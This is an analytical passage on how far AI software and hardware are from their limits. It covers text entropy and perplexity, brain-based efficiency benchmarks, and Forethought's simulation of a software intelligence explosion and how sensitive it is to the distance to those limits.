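Engineers also lack software for laying out reversible circuits and still draw most of them by hand. Thornton's RENESIS, released in August 2026, converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones and chooses among them by energy use. Thornton doesn't expect general-purpose reversible processors and sees more promise in hardware that constantly repeats the same calculation, including the arithmetic parts of AI chips.

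## How far is AI software from its limits?

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit on any chip, but AI software has no known equivalent. In principle, the limit would be the least computation that could produce a given level of ability. Mathematicians have found such minimums for a few precisely defined tasks, such as sorting a list by comparing pairs of items. Nobody has a precise definition of doing research well, so nobody can prove how little computation it takes.

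Even a precisely defined limit might be impossible to calculate. Every text has a shortest program that can produce it, but mathematicians have proved that no general method can find that program's length. The minimum computation needed to produce a capable system also depends on what the developer starts with. Copying a finished model takes almost no computation, and the copy has all the skills of the original. A limit on training therefore means little unless it specifies the starting point.

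Forecasters have no established limit for AI software, so they look instead at how predictable text is, how much computation a person needs to learn, and how much energy a brain uses.

### The entropy of text

Language models begin their training, in a stage called pretraining, by learning to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the model's loss on it is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 0.11 for 90%. The average over a long text is the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of choices:

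perplexity = e^loss

A model that predicts the rolls of a fair die can't get below a perplexity of 6, because all six results are equally likely. Text is also partly unpredictable. After the words "she was born in the month of", even the best possible predictor often can't know the next word. The uncertainty that remains for that predictor is the entropy of the text, and no model's average loss can be lower.

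Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text. In 1951 Shannon asked people to guess the next letter in English passages and estimated it at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Researchers now usually estimate a floor by training many models and extrapolating. In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the equation

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of training tokens. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave E, the irreducible loss.

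The team estimated E at 1.69. For its largest model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the equation gives a loss of 1.94, or 0.25 above the floor. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the data in 2024 and put E at 1.82. With their constants, Chinchilla is 0.16 above the floor. The refit reduced the estimated distance by more than a third for the same model.

E is also a paradigm limit, since it is the loss this family of models would approach with unlimited size and data. A different kind of model might predict the same text better.

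Loss approaches the floor, E, without ever reaching it, so the floor doesn't determine how many OOMs software can still gain. With the DeepMind team's constants, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about 30% of the remaining gap between the loss and E. Six OOMs would leave about an eighth of the gap, and sixteen would leave about a third of a percent. The importance of the later OOMs depends on how much ability the last small reductions in loss bring.

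### How a tiny fall in loss can matter

Suppose two models, A and B, are each writing a proof of 20,000 tokens. Most tokens are routine, but 20 of them decide which approach the proof takes, and a wrong choice at any of these ruins the proof. Model A gives each correct choice a probability of 50%, and model B gives it 95%. They predict all the other tokens equally well.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
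| Probability of each correct choice | 50% | 95% |
| Loss from these choices, averaged over all tokens | 0.00069 | 0.00005 |
| Probability of a correct proof | 1 in a million | 36% |

The losses differ by ln(0.95/0.5)/1,000, or 0.00064, which is less than 0.1% of a current leading model's loss. Yet one model almost never finds the proof, while the other finds it in about one of every three attempts.

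A model could achieve the same reduction in loss without getting any better at proofs, by assigning a 0.64% higher probability to the correct token at every tenth position. It could do this by learning where programmers put line breaks, for example. We therefore can't tell from the average loss whether a model has improved at the choices that matter. Real models usually improve at both kinds of prediction at once.

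### Does lower loss mean greater ability?

The two leading American AI companies took up this question in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Companies would agree on loss levels and not go below each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code.

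According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. These thresholds come from experience with earlier models and don't depend on knowing the floor, which is the entropy of OpenAI's code and is unknown. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would have closed 47% of the gap to the floor if the floor were 0.6, but only 24% if it were 0.3.

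Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's corresponding figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but doubts that it can serve as a limit by itself. Loss measures a model after pretraining but before the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

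The table lists the losses of some OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Most of the figures appear in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), and those for Astra appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
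| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss fell by 0.002. It rose by another 27 points between o3 and Astra, while the loss fell 70 times as much. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a lower loss, so a limit on how low the loss can go would have constrained the weaker model first. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had practically the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

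The timing doesn't match either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's loss hardly moved in that period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes how little GPT-4 differs on this measure from GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

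Then the loss began to fall quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, estimates that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. Capability indices showed no matching acceleration. METR's tentative explanation, as described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. Capability tests let a model write out many steps before it answers, while loss measures how well it predicts each token without that help.

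Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of open models' progress came without any improvement in perplexity. Ivanov took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a formula that predicts each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall, so about half of the progress (between 35% and 75%) came without any improvement in perplexity. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web pages, but it may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

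Models with lower loss tend to be more capable when developers train them in similar ways after pretraining. But even an exact figure for the entropy of text would give a limit for only one of the ways AI improves, and no comparable limit is known for reinforcement learning.

The distance to a threshold also would not show when models will reach it. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. From there, OpenAI would enter the range of 0.68 to 0.70 within 2.5 to 4 months at the pace since February, but it would take 1.5 to 2.5 years at the earlier pace.

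### How fast software improves

Researchers usually measure software progress by comparing how much computation older and newer methods need to reach the same loss. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for language models halves about every eight months, which makes software nearly three times as efficient each year. The uncertainty range was wide, from a halving time of five months (a 5.3-fold gain each year) to one of fourteen months (a 1.8-fold gain).

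Estimates of how fast AI software improves can vary a lot with the method used. OpenAI found that the efficiency of image-recognition programs doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI found that it doubled every 9 months. OpenAI compared programs at one fixed level of ability, whereas Epoch also counted gains from algorithms that work well only on the larger computers that had since become available.

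Earlier work had put the total gain from software between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, or 4.3 OOMs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the main innovations in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so part of what looks like software progress at a fixed scale depends on having more chips. If the chip supply stopped growing, developers might not be able to repeat that part.

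Recent disclosures suggest that software has contributed more than many people thought. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish revealed that the company had trained most of its models that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Those Claude models therefore used at most about five times as much compute as GPT-4, although fivefold yearly growth over three years would have allowed 125 times as much.

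backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. The figure also covers only single training runs. As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan stresses that Anthropic still needs large amounts of computing power for experiments and for producing artificial training data. A model that learns from such data starts with knowledge that other models paid for.

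A one-time catch-up could explain the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss more simply than a permanent speedup in software progress. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of stored research at once. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but its pace changed less because its loss had kept falling in the preceding years. A forecaster who extrapolated OpenAI's 2026 pace could mistake the catch-up for a new trend.

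### The brain as a benchmark for learning

A person learns to do research with far less computation than the largest AI training runs use, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, builds on this comparison to estimate how far software could still improve once AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company.

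The calculation starts with the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that matching the brain takes between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP a second, with 10^15 as a central guess. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at the central guess a person has used roughly 10^24 FLOP by the age of thirty. Davidson and Houlden assume that developers will train the first fully capable AI researcher with 10^28 FLOP, which is 10,000 times as much computation as a person needs to learn the same job. They widen this gap of 4 orders of magnitude to between 2 and 6 because both numbers are uncertain.

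People are not perfect learners, so Davidson and Houlden add gains beyond the human level.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Far more data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 | A scaling law measured on AI models, applied to the brain |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 | A rough count of hours spent studying |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | Judgement |
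| No need to fit a biological brain | 3 to 100 | Judgement |
| Combining what makes some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 | Judgement, from observed differences between people |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | Judgement |
| Copies that share information directly | 3 to 10 | Judgement |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 OOMs, and the high ones give 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was too high and that some gains might be counted twice, so they lowered the upper estimate to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to reach human efficiency gives 6 to 16 OOMs.

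The first item contributes most of the uncertainty. It would account for two-thirds of the variance in the total if each gain were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. It is also arguably the item best supported by measurement. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Davidson and Houlden treat each synapse as a parameter and each second of life as one piece of data, so a person learns from about 10^9 pieces. The DeepMind team's results suggest using about 20 tokens per parameter, which for 10^14 parameters would be two million times as much data as a person gets.

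The equation for loss can be used to estimate how much computation such a shortage wastes. A model with 10^14 parameters trained on a billion tokens would do no better than one with 250 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, which takes about 50,000 times less computation to train. But a second of seeing and hearing may well be worth more than one token. If it is worth a thousand, an equally good model would take only about 200 times less computation. The equation also comes from models with at most about 16 billion parameters, over 6,000 times fewer than the brain has synapses, and nobody has shown that brains follow it.

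The other items have even less support. Better teaching material clearly helps people learn, but no experiment rules out a gain of 3,000 instead of 300, or of 2 instead of 3. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their estimate relies on guesswork and that some gains could exceed their upper figures. But they also note that the gains they estimate would be much larger than any recorded in training efficiency. The largest example they found was a hundredfold improvement in three years, for models at GPT-2's level. Even the gain of 4.3 orders of magnitude that earlier work found for 2012 to 2023 is below the low end of their range.

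A person also starts learning with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the 10^24 FLOP figure excludes that evolution. The human genome can pass on only about a billion bits, far less than a large AI model stores, so evolution can't have given people much detailed knowledge. But it could have given them an excellent learning algorithm that would take a great deal of computation to find.

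The training runs of 2026 change the first part of the estimate. Davidson and Houlden's figure of 10^28 FLOP is more than a hundred times what Anthropic used to train most of its models that year. The estimate of 12 OOMs comes from an earlier Forethought note, which assumed 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6. That put the model 5 OOMs behind human learning, and adding the same 4 to 10 OOMs gave a range of 9 to 15.

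If developers could train the first fully capable AI researcher with 10^26 FLOP, it would be only 2 OOMs less efficient than a person, and Davidson and Houlden's total would drop from 6–16 OOMs to 4–14. The final figure may be higher than 10^26, because the 2026 models can't yet replace every researcher at an AI company. Still, if better software lets developers train such a researcher with less computation than expected, they will already have used up part of the room for improvement.

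Davidson and Houlden convert their total into 6 to 16 years of progress using the recent growth rate of effective compute, about tenfold a year. But they attribute only half of that growth, measured in OOMs, to software. If software progress alone had to cover the same distance, it would take 12 to 32 years without any acceleration.

### The brain as a benchmark for energy

The engineer Jacob Cannell used the brain to argue against a sudden takeoff. In *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Cannell argued roughly as follows:

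1. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the best practical computer, engineers who matched it could go on to improve their machines a millionfold, and AI might do this very quickly.
2. The need for reliable bits and for wires puts the practical minimum for a computer well above Landauer's limit.
3. Measured against that practical minimum, the brain is already close to the best that a conventional computer could do.
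4. Engineers will therefore have used up most of the available improvement by the time they match the brain, which leaves little for a sudden takeoff.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the third step. He had put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. A nerve cell irreversibly moves thousands of molecules and charged atoms to send a single signal, and Yudkowsky did not see how such a process could be within a factor of ten of the limit.

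Yudkowsky and Cannell were partly talking about different limits. The brain uses about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase 7 × 10^21 bits a second at Landauer's minimum. If the brain does 10^15 operations a second, that is enough energy for seven million erasures per operation. An operation needs about ten erasures by Forethought's reasoning, so the brain's headroom is nearly six OOMs, as Yudkowsky thought. Cannell's much smaller figure is for a paradigm limit, and it depends on which designs one considers practical.

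Ho and colleagues' estimate of what silicon chips could achieve is an independent check. The table compares the brain with their central estimate of the limit for 4-bit operations, 4.7 × 10^15 per joule, because a synapse stores an estimated four to five bits.

| Brain's operations per second | Operations per joule | Best silicon chip compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 9,400 times as efficient |
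| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 94 times as efficient |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | About equal |

Cannell is right if the brain does about 10^17 operations a second and far off if it does 10^13. With the central estimate, silicon could become about a hundred times as efficient as the brain, which is much less than a million times but more than Cannell argues is possible. The limit for silicon is also uncertain by a factor of five in either direction.

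The LessWrong writer DaemonicSigil objected in 2023 that Cannell's estimate of the energy used by wires applies only to particular kinds of wire, because physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit a given distance. A fibre in the brain's outer layer is typically about 0.3 micrometres thick, and charging it by the 0.1 volts of a nerve signal takes about 10^-19 joules per nanometre. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a wire in today's chips takes about the same. A wire in a chip with the best insulation they consider, running at 0.2 volts, would need less than a hundredth of that energy. The brain's wiring is therefore efficient by current standards but not close to a fundamental limit.

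The inference from efficiency to takeoff is weaker than the physics behind it. Low efficiency means each computation takes more energy, but it doesn't cap how much computation an AI can use. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains. Its chips also run through billions of steps a second, while nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second. Cannell's essay is mostly about hardware, and a machine no more efficient than the brain could still gain from better training data and algorithms, or from sharing what it learns with its copies.

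AI has also equalled or surpassed leading experts at some tasks while chips were still far from their physical limits. When OpenAI's models settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, NVIDIA's newest chip was a factor of 150 to 310 below the efficiency limit for silicon, depending on precision. At 4 bits, it was about a third as efficient as the central estimate for the brain. This shows that some superhuman abilities don't require chips near their limits. It doesn't refute Cannell's claim about matching the whole brain, because AI can't yet do everything people can.

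Cannell's argument does give a reason to doubt that engineers can easily gain the six OOMs of efficiency that remain before Landauer's limit. Natural selection strongly favored saving energy, yet brains still use far more than that limit requires. If practical computers can't get much beyond a hundred times the brain's efficiency, larger gains in AI would have to come from better software or from more chips and the power to run them.

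## How much does the distance matter in models of AI takeoff?

If the largest gains in AI have to come from software, the estimate that software can still improve by 6 to 16 OOMs could be an important input to a takeoff forecast. Forethought's 2025 model, by Davidson and Houlden, uses this estimate directly. It simulates what happens after AI takes over all the research at an AI company, and the user has to supply only four numbers, one of which is the distance to the limits of software. A forecaster can therefore change only the distance and see how much the result changes.

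### How the model works

The simulation starts when AI can replace every researcher at the company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on the company's stock of chips stays the same and only its software improves. Three equations describe the feedback loop:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L = d × S

S is the level of software, R is research input, L is the labour of the AI researchers, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a and d are constants. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If β is above 0, improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The exponent α sets the weight of labour relative to experiments. The third equation adds feedback, since better software supplies more research labour.

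Since C is fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα−β). Each doubling of software therefore changes the time needed for the next one by a constant factor:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p = λα, and r = λα/β is the returns to research, meaning the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If p is 0.3, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and 5.3% more when r is 0.8.

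If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. To prevent this, Forethought sets a ceiling D doublings above the starting point and lowers r by the same amount after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling:

r after n doublings = r₀ × (1 − n/D)

where r₀ is the value at the start. The simulation draws the four inputs at random from these ranges:

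| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research at the start (r₀) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour on the pace (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Forethought measures the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. It attributes half of that progress to software and half to more computing power, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

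| Progress | Chance of it within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Forethought describes the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and asks readers to trust at most one digit of each result.

### Where the other inputs come from

The initial speed-up is based mostly on judgement. Five AI researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress, and their answers imply that software progress would become about 10 times as fast. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. The model's equations give 15 times. Forethought chose a middle value of 8, lower than all three estimates, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

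The estimate of r starts from data on image recognition and then goes through five adjustments.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency gains in image recognition, compared with growth in the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better software also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't keep moving to larger hardware | 1.7 |
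| Returns get worse before the simulation starts | 1.2 |

The last step already depends on the distance. Forethought assumed that software was about 10 OOMs from its limits and that r would fall from 1.7 to zero at 0.17 per OOM. Three OOMs of progress by 2030 would then lower r by about 0.5. If the limits were only 5 OOMs away, the same reasoning would lower r by 1.0, to about 0.7, and progress would slow from the start. If they were 20 OOMs away, r would start at about 1.4. The simulation draws r₀ and the distance independently, so it leaves out this connection.

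### Converting the distance into doublings

The equations use the distance to the limits in doublings of software. A footnote in the paper converts years at a rate of four doublings a year, which would put the limits 24 to 64 doublings of effective compute away. Forethought, however, counts software in units of labour and treats one doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software, because a more capable researcher is worth more than an extra copy. On that basis the range is 48 to 128 doublings, with a midpoint of 88.

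The published results fit only the larger numbers. In 18% of runs, AI made ten years of overall progress within a year. That requires twenty years' worth of software progress, which is 80 doublings at the recent pace of one every three months. No run could have got that far if the limits were never more than 64 doublings away.

### What a more distant limit changes

In these equations, progress accelerates while r is above 1, and r falls to 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings to the ceiling. If r₀ is 1.2, acceleration ends after a sixth of the distance, however far away the ceiling is.

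The second concerns the highest speed that progress reaches. Each doubling multiplies the pace by 2^(p(1 − 1/r)). Adding up the exponents until r reaches 1 gives

peak pace ÷ starting pace ≈ 2^(pD(r₀ − 1 − ln r₀)/r₀)

The distance D is in the exponent, so it can have a very large effect, but it is multiplied by a term that is close to zero when r₀ is only slightly above 1. The table below shows results from the model's equations, using the middle values for the initial speed-up and p. The near limit is 6 years of progress away (48 doublings), and the far limit is 16 years of progress away (128 doublings).

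| r₀ | Peak pace, near limit | Peak pace, far limit | First-year progress, near limit | First-year progress, far limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | no acceleration | no acceleration | 1.0 years' worth | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.16 times the start | 1.48 times | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 times | 59 times | 5.5 | 13.6 |
| 3.6 | 39 times | 17,000 times | 6 | 16 |

When r₀ is 0.4, the distance makes almost no difference to the first year's progress. At the central value of 1.2, adding 10 orders of magnitude of headroom raises that progress by about half. When r₀ is 3.6, software almost reaches the ceiling within the year, so the distance determines how much progress there is.

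Around those central values, the other inputs matter more than the distance. With the limits 11 years' worth of progress away, raising the initial speed-up from 2 to 32 increases first-year progress from 1.1 to 6.7 years' worth, and raising r₀ from 0.4 to 3.6 increases it from 1 to 11 years' worth.

This explains why the distance affects the two headline results so differently. Three years of progress takes 24 doublings, which fit into a year if the initial speed-up is at least 6, even without any acceleration. All the limits in the simulation leave room for 24 doublings. Ten years of progress is impossible when the limits are less than ten years away, as they are in 40% of the runs, whatever the other inputs are. When Davidson raised the top of the distance range by 6 OOMs, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' progress rose by about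 10 percentage points.

### How returns fall on the way to the limit

Forethought acknowledges that lowering r in equal steps is a very specific assumption and could be too aggressive or too conservative. This assumption matters at least as much as the distance. The next table varies only the path that r takes, with r₀ at 1.2 and the other inputs at their middle values.

| Path of r | First-year progress, near limit | First-year progress, far limit |
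|---|---|---|
| Halves with each fifth of the distance | 2.1 years' worth | 3.3 |
| Falls in equal steps | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Stays at 1.2 until the ceiling | 6 | 16 |

If r stayed at 1.2, software would reach the near limit in about 9 months and the far limit in about 11. The last 80 doublings would take only about two months, because each would be faster than the last. The distance would then be the most important number in the forecast, even though r started only slightly above 1.

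History offers some support for each path. Steam engines and desalination kept improving at nearly full speed until they were within an order of magnitude of their physical limits, which supports the path where returns hold up for most of the distance. But clock speeds stopped rising and gains in computers' energy efficiency slowed while chips were still far from any physical limit, which supports an early decline. None of these records measures r, because a technology can keep improving at the same pace despite falling returns if its developers keep adding researchers. Forethought expects a decline because returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in software, and software may become more like those fields.

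*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 and calculates that, if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This acceleration also requires software to be far enough from its limits. With Forethought's p of 0.3, a tenfold increase in pace takes 23 doublings of software if r stays at 1.9, and 66 if it stays at 1.2. At an r of 1.2, software would therefore reach the near limit, at 48 doublings, before the pace had increased tenfold.

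### A limit on speed

The highest peak in the first table, 17,000 times the starting pace, is hard to believe. At that pace, software would double about once a minute, and a three-month training run shortened by the same factor would last less than eight minutes.

Forethought tested a version of the model in which AI developers use part of each software improvement to speed up training, so that training runs halve in length whenever the pace of progress doubles. The chance of three years' progress in one year changed by only one percentage point. This is reassuring for moderate accelerations, but the test sets no minimum length for a training run.

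Ord considers such a minimum very likely. Some improvements to AI, such as rewriting the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, take only seconds, but they affect a small part of the system and soon stop helping if nothing else changes. Once growth had levelled off at that minimum, extra headroom would prolong the period of fast progress without raising its top speed.

### Is the distance only a guess?

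Critics object that estimates of the distance are largely guesswork. One possible reply is that the estimate matters little for the more modest forecast of three years of progress in one year, which would remain likely if the limits were much further away. The reply doesn't work for more extreme forecasts. It also fails for the modest forecast if the limits are very close, because three years of progress would be impossible if the limits were less than that far away.

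The guess about distance is also tied to the guess about r. A critic who thinks the limits are 30 OOMs away has a reason to expect returns to decline more slowly, and therefore a higher r₀, both of which would make takeoff faster. But someone who thinks returns will fall for reasons unrelated to a ceiling, such as a shortage of good data, could accept the 30 OOMs and still expect a short burst.

### Does scarce computing power end the loop first?

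AI researchers test new ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold and the stock of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as many chips to experiment with.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate how much the need for computing power lowers r, the returns to software research. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across language models grew about threefold. Ho and Whitfill weight computing power by its share of research costs, roughly two-thirds. Total research input then grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r just below 1. Their other estimates, which measure input by the number of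 published papers, are above 1.

All these estimates describe a period when labour and computing power grew together. If AI supplied more labour but computing power stayed fixed, only the third of research input that comes from labour would grow. Returns would then be a third of each estimate, which is below 1 in every case. If no amount of thinking could replace experiments, the software loop could not sustain an explosion, whatever the value of r.

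Forethought made a much smaller correction for the same problem, lowering r from 4 to 3. It argues that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. It also argues that software improved in recent years even though companies could not run more of these experiments, because training runs grew as fast as the supply of chips. Dividing r by three at that step instead, and applying the remaining adjustments in proportion, gives an r₀ of about 0.5. Progress would then slow from the first doubling, and the distance to the limits would hardly affect the first year.

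Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how many improvements they find. This experiment would help in forecasting takeoff more than a better estimate of the limits would, because the two corrections put r on opposite sides of 1.

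Ho and Whitfill also warn that their figures may be wrong in either direction. Counting papers in one field leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting only OpenAI's resources leaves out academic research. Research input probably grew more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would raise the estimated returns.

### How long would an explosion last?

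According to Forethought, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM of progress, while Forethought expects at least several. The two forecasts are closer than they look if "last" refers to acceleration. In the equations, when r₀ is 1.2, progress accelerates for only the first 1.8 OOMs if the limits are 11 OOMs away, and for exactly one OOM if they are 6 OOMs away.

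Forethought expects a longer explosion because progress can stay fast long after it starts to slow. In the same central case, the pace falls back to its starting level after about 3.5 OOMs of progress, and to its level before AI took over the research after about 6. Most of that progress comes from the initial eightfold speed-up. Someone who thought full automation would only double the pace of research would expect a much shorter burst, even with the same r₀ and distance.

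### Models that give the limit a smaller role

A takeoff model can also leave out physical limits. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers. In the paper's model, this requires fast enough improvement in both efficiency (how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

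Each condition has its own version of r, and progress accelerates in the long run only if both exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate is based on the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, although the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments.

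That calculation doesn't include the distance to any limit. Its largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurs in 0% of simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Every one of these explosions would eventually have to stop at a ceiling, which the model leaves out, so it can be used to estimate whether progress would accelerate but not how far it would go.

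In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI ability levels off in the last stage "at the limits of intelligence". But the fastest takeoffs depend on how quickly AI gets better at choosing what to investigate, which the group calls research taste, compared with how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips.

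With the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 43% chance that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in less than three years. Lifland raises this to 60% after considering factors the model leaves out. The two main ones are unrelated to the distance from physical limits: AI could also speed up chip production and the wider economy, and companies could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

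### What the evidence from 2026 can measure

AI already does much of the work at the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with only general direction from people rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

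These figures bear mainly on when the simulated scenario might begin. They don't measure r, which compares the growth of results with the growth of effort. Suppose a company's software becomes eight times as efficient, which is three doublings. If cumulative research effort grew fourfold over the same period, which is two doublings, r is 1.5. If effort really grew sixteenfold because AI did far more of the work than the company realised, r is 0.75. The same progress would support opposite conclusions about takeoff. To tell which is right, forecasters would need to know how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, which Chan and colleagues want companies to report.

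Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that AI progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. A new method can produce such a jump without any feedback from AI research, so the finding is only weak evidence about r. It shows that developers had not exhausted the ways to improve AI, but not how many remain.

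Even a precise measurement of r in one year would not settle how a takeoff would later unfold. Ord shows that returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how they will change. A forecaster would most like to know how quickly r falls as software improves, since that determines when acceleration ends, whether or not anyone knows the ceiling. In Forethought's central case, r falls by only about 0.11 for each OOM of progress, while Tadepalli's 95% interval for the returns to efficiency is nearly twenty times that wide.

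## What follows for forecasts of computing power and energy?

Forethought's simulation keeps the stock of chips fixed, so it doesn't need an energy forecast. In reality companies add chips quickly, and the electricity those chips need depends on two quantities:

power = operations per second ÷ operations per joule

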